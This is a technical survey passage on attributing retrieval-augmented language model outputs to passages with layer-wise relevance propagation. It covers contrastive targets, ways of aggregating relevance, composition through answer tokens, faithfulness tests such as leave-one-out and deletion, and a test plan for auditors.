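When the target is the logit of "1973", passage 3 gets positive relevance, perhaps because a sentence about an opening makes any year more likely. But passage 3 raised the logit of "1932" even more. When the target is the logit of "1973" minus that of "1932", passage 3 scores −2, and the question scores zero because it contributed equally to both.

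In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) proposed this kind of target for gradient methods and used it to explain why a model preferred one token to a chosen alternative. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) computed a token's contribution to the difference by subtracting its contribution to one logit from its contribution to the other. The same subtraction works for LRP if the auditor keeps negative relevance, because the forward pass fixes the factors by which the rules multiply incoming relevance. A single backward pass starting with +1 at one logit and −1 at the other therefore gives the same result as running a pass for each logit and subtracting.

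The auditor has to choose the rival, and a careless choice produces an answer to the wrong question. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the many near-equivalents in a model's vocabulary compete for probability. If the runner-up to "1973" was "October", contrasting the two explains why the model gave the year first, which is a matter of wording. A value from a competing passage, such as "1932", is usually a better rival. Many answer tokens have no sensible rival.

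The log-probability avoids this choice by comparing the token with the whole vocabulary. Its slope is $1 - p_w$ for the logit of the chosen token $w$ and $-p_v$ for the logit of any other token $v$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. With only two candidates, this amounts to the contrastive target multiplied by the rival's probability. A logit gap of 3 gives "1932" a probability of about 0.047, so the differences of 5 and −2 in the table shrink to 0.24 and −0.09. The ranking within the row stays the same. But if an auditor adds up rows for many answer tokens, the tokens to which the model gave lower probability dominate the total, while those with probability near 1 add very little, even if they state an important fact.

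Summed log-probability is still a natural target for whole responses. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses it, as does *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which is not an LRP method. *DeltaTrace* runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original passages and once with an end-of-sequence token in place of every passage token, and divides the measured change in log-probability among the replaced tokens. It avoids the vanishing slopes by using the slope of the line between the two runs instead of the slope at a single point. In the table's example, a prompt with only the question would give each year a probability of 0.5. The passages raise the log-probability of "1973" from −0.69 to −0.05, and their tokens would share the full increase of 0.64.

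### Contrastive attribution on benchmark failures

The largest trial of LRP with a contrastive target concerns model errors rather than retrieved passages. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected failures of small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks and examined why the models scored a wrong token above a right one. They applied AttnLRP to the wrong token's logit minus the right token's, so positive relevance marks prompt tokens that favored the wrong token.

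Tan and colleagues used four large language models to mark the first wrong token in each response, and human annotators checked the cases in which at least two models agreed. Substituting the right token had to lead the model to a correct response. They also required a logit gap above 1, meaning that the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the right one, and most failures did not meet these criteria.

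| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable cases | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

The most common obstacle was the lack of a suitable right token, which ruled out about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2. The choice of token seems to matter less. When Tan and colleagues tried three other right tokens for each of 12 failures, on average 7.5 of the ten prompt tokens that contributed most to the error stayed the same.

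In one usable case, a user asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". In the relevance map, the word "commas" in the instruction had no negative relevance for that comma, but it had clear negative relevance for the larger Qwen3-4B. Tan and colleagues call the smaller model's error underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Overweighting an irrelevant token was also frequent in the coding and agent tasks.

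Prompt relevance alone explained most usable cases on the three benchmarks other than MATH. Tan and colleagues also built graphs of how relevance moved between layers, which explained some of the remaining cases, but many mathematical errors stayed unexplained. In one, the model wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit of $(1.0175)^{20}$, and no token in the prompt would reveal such an arithmetic slip. In an appendix covering 57 usable cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, prompt relevance gave no clue in 23 (40%). Tan and colleagues describe the 57 as all the usable cases, but the percentages in the main text imply about 145 for the same benchmarks.

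These explanations also depend on how people interpret coloured maps. On their first attempt, two annotators agreed on the pattern in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed the categories, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 83%. Underweighting is also an easy conclusion to reach, because whenever the model chose the wrong token, the tokens that favoured the right one had by definition contributed too little.

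Tan and colleagues computed something close to a passage score when they compared model sizes on IFEval. They grouped relevance into three parts of the input: the constraint, the task description and the answer so far. In cases that larger models got right, all three parts counted against the error, while in cases they still got wrong, the distribution hardly changed with size. This is partly expected, because relevance roughly tracks the logit gap, which turns negative when a model prefers the right token. The breakdown also shows that the constraint, which hadn't counted against the error in the smallest model, clearly did so in the larger ones.

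The study also compared three attribution methods on 60 randomly chosen failures. For each method, Tan and colleagues masked prompt tokens from the highest score down until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures in which the error went away |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that either LRP variant is adequate for this purpose. The gap between them is small, and the test is lenient. It counts any change away from the error as a success, even if the model then ranks another wrong token highest, and it has no baseline of randomly masked tokens. The results still suggest that a few highly ranked tokens strongly affect the model's choice. The GAIA2 cases are also encouraging for retrieval because they show AttnLRP running on prompts of more than 12,000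 tokens, though with a model of only 4 billion parameters.

### How aggregation decides the ranking

Once the auditor has a row of the matrix, the method of combining token scores can determine which passage ranks highest. Suppose passage A has 200 tokens with a relevance of 0.01 each, and passage B has 20 tokens with 0.05 each. Passage C has 100 tokens whose positive scores sum to 1.5 and whose negative scores sum to −1.5.

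| Passage | Sum | Mean | Absolute sum | Sum of positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **2.0** | 0.01 | 2.0 | **2.0** |
| B | 1.0 | **0.05** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | **3.0** | 1.5 |

The sum ranks A first, the mean ranks B first and the absolute sum ranks C first, all from the same token scores.

The sum should be the default for estimating influence because it is the only one of the four that conserves relevance at the passage level. Cutting a passage in two divides its sum between the halves without changing the total. But long passages can collect many tiny scores, some of them noise. A might have a higher sum than B because the model gathered weak evidence from all over A, or just because A is ten times as long.

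The mean is better for finding the densest evidence, for instance when an auditor has time to read only a few sentences, but it depends heavily on where the system splits texts into passages. If the retriever had returned B with another 180 tokens of zero relevance, B's mean would have fallen to 0.005, below A's, even though the model had used the same words.

The absolute sum measures how much relevance a passage received, both positive and negative. It helps screen for passages that contain conflicting evidence, such as an article that gives both a building's planned opening date and its actual one. It can't show whether a passage favoured the answer, and noise in the token scores adds up instead of cancelling out. For a passage like C, reporting +1.5 and −1.5 separately is most informative, because the plain sum is zero, the same as for a passage with no influence.

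Keeping only positive scores is a common compromise. Liang and colleagues ranked sentences this way on 48 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different passages, and selected the top sentences up to 30% of the text. With AttnLRP scores, the selection included every annotated supporting sentence for 87.5% of the questions, the highest rate among seven methods and one question ahead of DeltaTrace. But when they masked individual tokens in score order on the same questions, AttnLRP had the worst result of the seven. Adding up scores over a sentence may smooth out errors in individual tokens. It is also possible that the model did not use all the annotated sentences, since the annotations mark which sentences support the answer.

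Aggregation can also work on spans shorter than a passage. *rag_highlights*, a public demo by the Hugging Face developer m-ric, used LXT to score each input token for each output token, then merged neighbouring tokens into spans and linked parts of an answer to the corresponding source text. The developer warned that it slowed generation considerably and supported only Llama and Mixtral models. By May 2025, the demo's page displayed a runtime error. Another public demo, *MIRAGE*, also uses AttnLRP to generate citations for retrieved text.

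### Relevance that falls outside the passages

Every row also includes relevance scores for the question, the instructions and the formatting markers. Dropping these columns and rescaling the passage scores to 100% can make an answer look well grounded when the passages hardly mattered. If passage 1 received 0.3, passage 2 received 0.1 and the question received 9.6, rescaling would raise passage 1's share from 3% to 75%.

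It is better to list the question and the instructions separately in the result. Relevance on the question is normal because the model needs the question to answer. A contrastive target removes the part of that relevance that favoured all candidates equally. If most of the relevance is still on the question with this target, the auditor has reason to check whether the model answered from parametric memory.

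Many models direct a large amount of attention to the first token regardless of what it is. This is known as an attention sink, and the token's relevance can far exceed that of every other token. Tan and colleagues therefore excluded the first token and other special tokens when scaling their maps, dividing by the largest absolute score among the remaining tokens. This makes the maps readable, but the excluded relevance can matter. In one MATH case, the graph showed that the first token drove the error and the reasoning in the prompt contributed very little. An auditor should leave such tokens out of the ranking but still report how much relevance they received.

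*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* also skips punctuation and formatting tokens. Skipping them within passages needs more care, because a table full of separators loses more tokens than plain prose, and comparing passages by summed relevance then puts the table at a disadvantage.

### Relevance on earlier answer tokens

Each answer token becomes an input once the model has written it, so the relevance for a later token can be assigned to earlier tokens in the answer. Suppose a user asks who was prime minister of Australia when the Sydney Opera House opened. Passage A gives the opening date, and passage B lists prime ministers with their years in office. The model writes, "It opened in 1973, when the prime minister was Gough Whitlam."

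If we treat "1973" as token 1 and "Whitlam" as token 2, ignoring the words in between, token 2 gets 0.7 of its relevance from token 1 and 0.3 from passage B. Its row contains nothing for passage A, even though the model needed the date to find the right name. Some relevance can still reach A directly, because the internal vectors at the position of "1973" carry information from the passages, but any relevance assigned to the written token itself goes no further.

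To trace token 1's relevance further back, the auditor runs a second backward pass for that token. Suppose token 1 drew 0.9 of its relevance from passage A and 0.1 from the question. Multiplying the shares along each path gives the composed shares.

| Source | Direct share in "Whitlam" | Composed share |
|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| Passage B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Question | 0 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
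| Token 1 ("1973") | 0.70 | passed on |

An auditor who discarded the answer columns would have credited passage B with everything. After composition, A gets the larger share.

The multiplication assumes that token 2 depended on token 1 for the same reasons that the model wrote token 1. That is plausible for a date that the model looks up in a list, but less so if "Whitlam" depended on "1973" only as a sign that a name should come next. In that case, passage A's 0.63 is too high.

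The problem gets worse as responses get longer. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before the answer, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes the same two routes, direct and through intermediate tokens, in models that reason about images. In conversations with AI agents, the source of a statement may lie many turns back. *Tokengeist* (2026) compared attributing a statement to all earlier turns at once with tracing it back turn by turn. On TauBench, a set of such conversations, tracing raised the share of true source turns found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two attention-based scorers. But it also raised the share from 39.8% to 76.5% for a scorer that only compares the meaning of texts and uses no information from inside the model. Much of the improvement therefore comes from following the structure of the conversation, and it doesn't show that the scores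 capture influence.

### Composing shares over a whole response

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, extend the two-step calculation to every path through a response. Their method, CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), takes the matrix of scores from any attribution method, replaces negative values with zero and rescales each row to add up to one. The result is a matrix $A$ of direct shares. A generated token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the sum over paths of every length comes to an end:

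$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers paths through one intermediate token, and so on. In the row for the token under study, the entries for the prompt again add up to one, as 0.63, 0.30 and 0.07 do.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up direct scores alone, using five ways of producing those scores. Three change or remove parts of the input, one uses integrated gradients (gradients averaged between a blank input and the real one), and one multiplies integrated gradients by attention weights. They didn't test LRP. The models were Llama 3 and Qwen3 versions with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were copying facts from a list, solving word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and answering questions that need several facts.

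CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons that deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the response's probability fell. The average improvement was 11% on the copying and question tasks and 16% on the word problems. The average faithfulness gains of up to 40% claimed in the abstract come from another measure, attribution coverage, which checks whether each sentence needed for a word problem gets between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. Coverage is higher when attribution is spread evenly, and composition tends to spread it out, but a model doesn't have to rely equally on every sentence it needs.

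CAGE improved coverage in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The three losses were small, and all were with the methods based on integrated gradients, which are closer to LRP than the others. On Qwen3-8B, for example, coverage fell from 0.582 to 0.580 with integrated gradients, but it rose from 0.230 to 0.425 when the scores came from removing sentences. LRP may therefore gain less than the averages suggest.

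Discarding negative scores also hides from an auditor which passages counted against an answer. Passage 3, which counted against "1973" in the earlier example, would score zero. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative shares make the calculation unstable, because their signs flip along a path and they can grow extremely large. In a check on 100 questions with Qwen3-8B, the full version gave the best results when scores came from removing sentences. But with attention times integrated gradients, keeping only positive values without rescaling did slightly better, even though they write that relaxing either constraint consistently made results worse.

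For LRP, rescaling each row also hides how much relevance the rules absorbed. It passes on any large share that the first token received, so the auditor has to exclude that token before composing. Reporting the signed direct scores next to the composed shares keeps opposing passages visible.

A composed share can also go to a passage that doesn't contain the claim. In one copying example, the model listed facts 2, 3 and 5, and Walker and Ewetz traced the sources of only the last two. CAGE also credited fact 2, which they interpret as the model keeping track of what it had already listed. Fact 2 may have influenced the later statements, but it doesn't support either of them, and a system that turned composed shares into citations would cite it incorrectly.

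Composition needs a row for every generated token, so a response of 500 tokens takes 500 backward passes with LRP. DeltaTrace reduces the computation by using the log-probability of the whole response, including reasoning, as its target. Passage A then gets credit for "1973" directly, as part of the response, without any multiplication along paths. But the score covers everything the model wrote, so an auditor who needs the sources of "Whitlam" alone still has to trace them through the date.

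## Testing whether the attribution is faithful

Passage scores can look sensible and still misrepresent what the model used. Researchers can't check this directly in a large network, so they change the prompt and compare the effect on the target with the relevance scores. LRP's performance on this test depends heavily on how they change the prompt.

### Removing and restoring text

One test compares relevance with leave-one-out, written for a target $f$, a prompt $x$ and a token $i$ as

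$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without token $i$. The tester computes this for every token and then the Pearson correlation between these changes and the relevance scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two lists rise and fall in proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The same formula works for whole passages. *AttriBoT* (2024) applies it to the log-probability of a complete response, which takes one forward pass for the full prompt and one more for each passage removed.

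A deletion test removes tokens one at a time, from most to least relevant, without restoring any, and records the target after each removal until no tokens are left. If the attribution is faithful, the target should fall quickly. The tester then starts again with all the tokens and removes them in the opposite order, and the target should fall slowly. The usual score is the average target in the second run minus the average in the first, so a random order scores about zero.

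Insertion starts from a blank prompt and restores tokens one at a time. Achtibat and colleagues point out that restoring the least relevant tokens first produces the same partial prompts as deleting the most relevant first. An insertion score therefore adds no independent evidence if a deletion test has covered both orders.

### AttnLRP's published evaluation

Achtibat and colleagues ran deletion tests in both orders on Llama 2-7B, using 4,000 IMDB film reviews and 4,000 Wikipedia articles. For the reviews, they explained the output of a sentiment classifier built on top of the model. For the articles, they explained the model's prediction of the next word after 512 tokens. They removed a token by setting its input vector to zero.

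| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP's lead is far larger than the standard errors, which were about 0.05 on IMDB and 0.13 on Wikipedia. But only about half of its lead over CP-LRP comes from its attention rules. When Achtibat and colleagues used the AttnLRP rules in the attention layers alone, the scores rose to 2.09 on IMDB and 9.49 on Wikipedia. The rest of the lead came from the rule for gated feed-forward layers, where the baseline was their own extension of CP-LRP.

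A later result raises doubts about how well such tests can distinguish between attribution maps. Bakish and colleagues ran perturbation tests on a Llama 2-7B model fine-tuned on IMDB. On their main measure, AttnLRP scored 0.779 and relevance for token positions alone scored 0.771. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3-8B, the scores were 0.365 and 0.374. Positions may carry a real signal, as Bakish and colleagues argue, or the test may barely separate quite different maps. Their results tables don't include scores for a random order, which would help decide between these explanations.

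### Known answers and equal amounts of text

Some tests avoid removing text by using a task where grammar determines which word is relevant. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys". Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, collected about 29,000 natural sentences of this kind. They explained the logit of the predicted verb form minus that of the other form, and kept only sentences where the model predicted correctly. The table shows how highly each method ranked the verb's subject, with 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on, averaged over sentences. ALTI-Logit, from Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, is another method that holds attention weights fixed.

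| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | not tested | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP was the best of these methods on Llama and the worst on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain the reversal, given that the architectures are similar. So an auditor can't assume that a method validated on one model family will work on another.

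The results also depended on the measure. One measure counted a token as correctly scored only if its relevance was positive inside the subject, or zero or negative outside it. Both LRP variants did worse than random on this measure, and Arras and colleagues concluded that its assumption about the sign of relevance was wrong. They also found that an earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence instead of the verb's own subject. With the correct labels, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 on GPT-2 small, compared with a published score of about 0.60.

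Even perfect labels show only which word the model should have used, which may not be the word it did use. If the labels mark "keys" but the model took the plural from "these" in "these keys", a faithful map would highlight "these" and score lower. Achtibat and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe their check against marked answers in SQuAD as a test of plausibility.

Tests that remove text are also flawed because their results depend on how much text is left, as Huang and Chan (2026) showed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. One such test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. A method that gives generally high scores keeps more text and so gets a better result. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average,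 while four gradient methods kept 18 to 21. Random scores did better on the test, with 0.132 against at most 0.089 for the gradient methods.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power, chosen so that each method keeps the same share of the text. For example, squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.64 and 0.04, which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.34 but preserves the order.

With this control, all eight methods beat random scores when the test kept the highly scored tokens. When it removed them, three of the eight still did worse than random on one of the two main models, and two did on the other. The main comparison doesn't include LRP. To use the test with LRP, an auditor would have to convert signed relevance into probabilities, and that conversion could affect the result.

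### How the order of multiplication changes relevance

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct challenge to LRP's faithfulness. It starts from implementation invariance, the requirement that an attribution method explain two networks in the same way if they give the same output for every input.

AttnLRP fails this requirement on the product $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which has an output of 24. Its rule splits relevance equally at each multiplication, so the attribution depends on which two numbers the computer multiplies first. If it starts with $x_1x_2$, then $x_3$ receives 12 and the other two inputs receive 6 each. If it starts with $x_2x_3$, then $x_1$ receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each.

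| Input | Relevance for $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | Relevance for $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 2$ | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| $x_2 = 3$ | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| $x_3 = 4$ | 12 | 6 | 24 |

An input's share is halved once for every multiplication between it and the output, so which input gets 12 depends on how the multiplications are grouped. Leave-one-out gives 24 for each input, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero.

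Achtibat and colleagues also derived a rule for a product of $N$ factors that gives each factor an equal share. Software that handled the three-way product as a single operation would therefore return 8, 8 and 8. These scores are proportional to the leave-one-out changes but still smaller, because the changes add up to 72 while conservation requires the scores to add up to 24.

You et al. then tested the problem on small networks with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The attention readout is then a plain product of queries, keys and values, and the multiplications can be grouped either way. They built two networks with the same weights but different groupings, which recognised handwritten digits with 85% accuracy after training. The outputs were identical, but AttnLRP's maps for the two networks correlated at only 0.79. The maps' correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and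 −0.07.

A method can satisfy implementation invariance and still disagree badly with leave-one-out results. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both networks, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37.

The finding may matter less for an audit than the small example suggests. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications, so the software can't regroup them. You et al. could not run the same test on standard attention and say only that it may have a similar weakness. An auditor who uses the same code on the same model will still get a consistent map, but a consistent map isn't necessarily faithful.

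### Two tests of BERT, with different winners

You et al. also compared the LRP variants on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model fine-tuned to classify sentiment. The datasets were SST, which consists of short excerpts from film reviews, and IMDB. They hid tokens through the attention mask instead of setting the token vectors to zero.

| Method | SST correlation | SST deletion | IMDB correlation | IMDB deletion |
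|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did, but the two variants were almost equal on IMDB. You et al. suggest that longer reviews have more correlated features. In the deletion tests, AttnLRP performed best on SST and CP-LRP performed best on IMDB.

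AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 on SST is too small to mean much. You et al. also tested mixtures of the two variants. Using AttnLRP in the first layer and CP-LRP in all the others scored 0.98 on the deletion test, compared with 0.79 for CP-LRP throughout. Changing the rule in one layer therefore changed the score by 0.19, almost five times the gap between the variants.

You and colleagues used the mixtures to find the source of the disagreement with leave-one-out. On SST, using CP-LRP only in the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, while using it only in the first six raised it to 0.29. They conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this less strongly, because the correlation stayed between 0.20 and 0.30 for every mixture and fell from 0.25 to 0.20 when CP-LRP was used in only the last two layers.

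They offer two reasons why the softmax rule might fail. The first, which fits how the rule works, is that it relies on slopes at the actual attention scores and so can miss the large effect of removing a token. The second is that a softmax with equal scores still produces equal weights, so LRP spreads relevance evenly over tokens that contributed nothing. But AttnLRP's rule gives no relevance to a score of zero. The experiment also can't fully isolate the softmax, because switching to CP-LRP changes how relevance is split between weights and values.

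You et al. acknowledge that their evidence is limited to a toy formula, BERT and a simple linear-attention network, and that masking may create unusual inputs. They offer no remedy but suggest treating larger parts of the attention layer as a single operation. BERT also lacks the gated layers that accounted for about half of AttnLRP's advantage on Llama 2.

### Why the tests disagree

An attribution can do well on correlation with leave-one-out and badly on deletion, or the reverse. The correlation depends on the size of every score, but deletion uses only their order. Deletion also removes tokens one after another, so every token after the first is removed from an already damaged prompt, whereas leave-one-out removes each token from the intact prompt.

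In the deletion test on SST, You and colleagues first removed tokens starting with the most relevant. The average target was 0.05 for AttnLRP, 0.22 for CP-LRP and 0.33 for leave-one-out, where lower is better. When they started with the least relevant, the averages were 0.88, 1.00 and 1.11, where higher is better. Leave-one-out was therefore the best of the three at finding words the model didn't need, but the worst at finding words whose joint removal lowered the target. CP-LRP came second in both tests. Its higher correlation with leave-one-out shows that the two methods are similar, but doesn't by itself make CP-LRP more faithful.

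You et al. also used different units on IMDB. They ran the deletion test on blocks of 16 tokens to save time, but computed leave-one-out for single tokens. A long review may repeat the same opinion, so removing one word often changes little.

Another difference is whether the attention weights can change. After a removal, the model normally recomputes them and may give more weight to text that had received little. Huang and Chan describe an alternative that keeps the weights from the original prompt. CP-LRP also assumes fixed weights, so it should have an advantage in that version. Running both versions could show whether a disagreement between the LRP variants comes from the information the model took from the text or from how it computed its attention weights.

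### When two passages state the same fact

Duplicate passages are the most serious problem for leave-one-out in a RAG system. Suppose the retriever returns the three passages about Sydney from the earlier example and a fourth that repeats the opening date in passage 1. The target is the logit of "1973" minus the logit of "1932", which is 5.0 with the full prompt.

In this made-up case, the question contributes 0.5, passage 2 contributes 0.7 and passage 3 contributes nothing. Having the date in the prompt adds 3.5, no matter how many passages contain it. The wording of passage 1 adds 0.2 and the wording of passage 4 adds 0.1.

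| Passages removed | Target | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (opening date) | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 (design competition) | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 (bridge) | 5.0 | 0 |
| 4 (opening date again) | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.2 | 3.8 |

Leave-one-out ranks passage 2 highest, although it doesn't contain the opening date. Removing passages 1 and 4 together produces a change of 3.8, while the changes from removing each separately add up to 0.3, so only the joint removal shows how much the answer depended on them.

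Suppose LRP divides the shared 3.5 equally, so that the four passages receive 1.95, 0.7, 0 and 1.85. The correlation of these scores with leave-one-out is about −0.07, which would normally count as a failure, but LRP does better on the deletion test, where a lower average target is better. Removing passages in LRP's order (1, 4, 2, 3) gives targets of 4.8, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 1.75. Removing them in leave-one-out's order (2, 1, 4, 3) gives 4.3, 4.1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 2.35.

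Even removing the pair can't show which copy the model used. The table is consistent with the model using both copies, or using only passage 1 and switching to passage 4 once passage 1 was removed. An auditor could change the year in one copy and see which year the model outputs, but that would create a conflict that the original prompt didn't have.

The opposite problem arises when an answer needs information from two passages, such as a date from one and a list of prime ministers from the other. Removing either passage ruins the answer, so the changes from removing each one separately add up to more than the change from removing both, just as the three changes of 24 added up to more than the product's output.

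Experiments confirm that copies of a fact make the results of removal tests misleading. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) masked regions of long visual documents to see whether the answer changed. In one comparison, masking a single region made that region seem unnecessary for 41% to 56% of the items, although removing every copy of the fact changed the answer. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, CUE-R, that duplicated a retrieved item word for word. Answers were as accurate as before, but the model's internal attribution shifted, so a duplicate can change how a model reaches an answer.

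Abbas and colleagues tested leave-one-out as a way to tell whether a claim came from the passages or from memory. It scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on their six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing all the passages at once raised the scores only to between 0.619 and 0.751. They attribute the weak results to redundant evidence.

Removing passages in random combinations doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Abbas and colleagues also ran ContextCite, which fits a simple linear model to the results of many random removals. With 64 removals per claim on Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.507, no better than chance. This may be partly because a linear model adds up separate effects and cannot represent that either copy is enough.

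Grouping the copies first is more promising. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) clusters passages with equivalent content, removes each cluster as a whole, and scores it by how much the new answers differ from the original. In the Sydney example, passages 1 and 4 would form one cluster with a change of 3.8. The method depends on good clustering, because two passages about the same building can look alike but give different dates.

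### Unusual prompts and missing evidence

Removing tokens can also change the target simply because the altered prompt is unlike anything in the model's training data. If a third of the prompt's token vectors are set to zero, the model may assign its answer a lower probability regardless of what those tokens contained. Comparing both deletion orders reduces this problem because both runs damage the prompt, but it doesn't eliminate it because some tokens matter more to the structure of a sentence.

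Removing whole passages is less disruptive, because the number of passages in a RAG prompt often varies. But it moves later passages forward, which can affect the model. Replacing a passage with an unrelated one of the same length keeps the other passages in place but may distract the model.

A removal test should leave the question in place. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that removing the question disrupts the answer regardless of the evidence, so the test can give the question overwhelming credit. It also notes that attribution scores that look stable under removal can be misleading for this reason.

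Published tests on realistic RAG prompts are scarce. The experiments above used single sentences, film reviews, multiple-choice questions and Wikipedia extracts, and the newest model they tested LRP on was Llama 3.2, from 2024. The small HotpotQA trial by Liang and colleagues is the closest to retrieval, and its results for AttnLRP were mixed. Tan and colleagues used newer Qwen3 models in their 60-case comparison, but they studied model errors. No known published study compares either LRP variant with removing passages, alone and in pairs, on long prompts and current models.

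### A test plan for a retrieval system

An auditor who wants to rely on LRP therefore has to test it on the system being audited. Arras and colleagues suggest first checking the code by setting all the model's biases to zero, in which case CP-LRP's relevance should add up to the target. This check doesn't work for AttnLRP, because its softmax rule absorbs relevance. The main test needs a sample of perhaps 50 answers typical of the system, and the effect of removal should be measured on the same target that LRP explains.

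1. Remove each passage alone, leaving the question, the instructions and the answer unchanged. Also remove all the passages together. If the target hardly moves even then, removal can't rank the passages for that answer.
2. Remove the passages in pairs. For ten passages, the full prompt, the single removals and all the pairs take 56 forward passes. For twenty they take 211, so it may be better to test only suspected duplicates and pairs among the five highest-ranked passages.
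3. Group passages whose joint removal changes the target much more than their separate removals combined, and add up their relevance.
4. Delete the groups in order of relevance, then in reverse. Compare the result with random orders of the same groups and with an order based on length, because long passages tend to collect more relevance. Five groups allow 120 orders but only 32 different prompts, so 32 forward passes cover every order. For larger numbers, 100 random orders should be enough.
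5. Repeat part of the test with unrelated passages of equal length in place of the removed ones.

The auditor should stop using the maps for this system if, across the sample, they do no better than random orders or the order based on length. Success on a few answers is weak evidence, because with five groups a random ranking puts the most influential one first in about 10 of 50 answers. It has about a 3% chance of doing so in 16 or more. The auditor should therefore require at least 16 before concluding that the maps beat chance, and far more if the audit has serious consequences.

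A map for one answer can fail even if the method passes overall. The auditor should discard the map if removing the top group changes the target no more than removing a random group of similar length, or if removing a group with almost no relevance causes the largest drop. If replacing the passages with unrelated text instead of removing them reverses the result, the test is inconclusive, and the auditor should report that the source is undetermined.

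## Choosing between relevance propagation and other ways of tracing sources

An auditor who has to remove passages to check LRP could skip LRP and use the removal results as the attribution. Several methods do this, while others rely on citations, attention weights or gradients. The main practical difference is that removal takes more compute with each extra passage, whereas LRP's compute depends on how many answer tokens the auditor wants to explain.

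### Citations and attention weights

The easiest option is to have the model cite passages as it writes, which requires access only to its text. But a citation shows only what the model wrote about its sources, and Khan and Bhuyan changed citations by copying a few words into another passage. Models also leave citations out. In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), Qi, Sarti and colleagues asked two 7-billion-parameter models to cite passages in long answers to questions from ELI5, a set drawn from a Reddit forum. Zephyr left 54.5% of its sentences uncited, and Llama 2 left 62.4%. Both models date from 2023, and models trained to cite should follow the citation format more reliably, but that training doesn't ensure that the cited passage influenced the answer.

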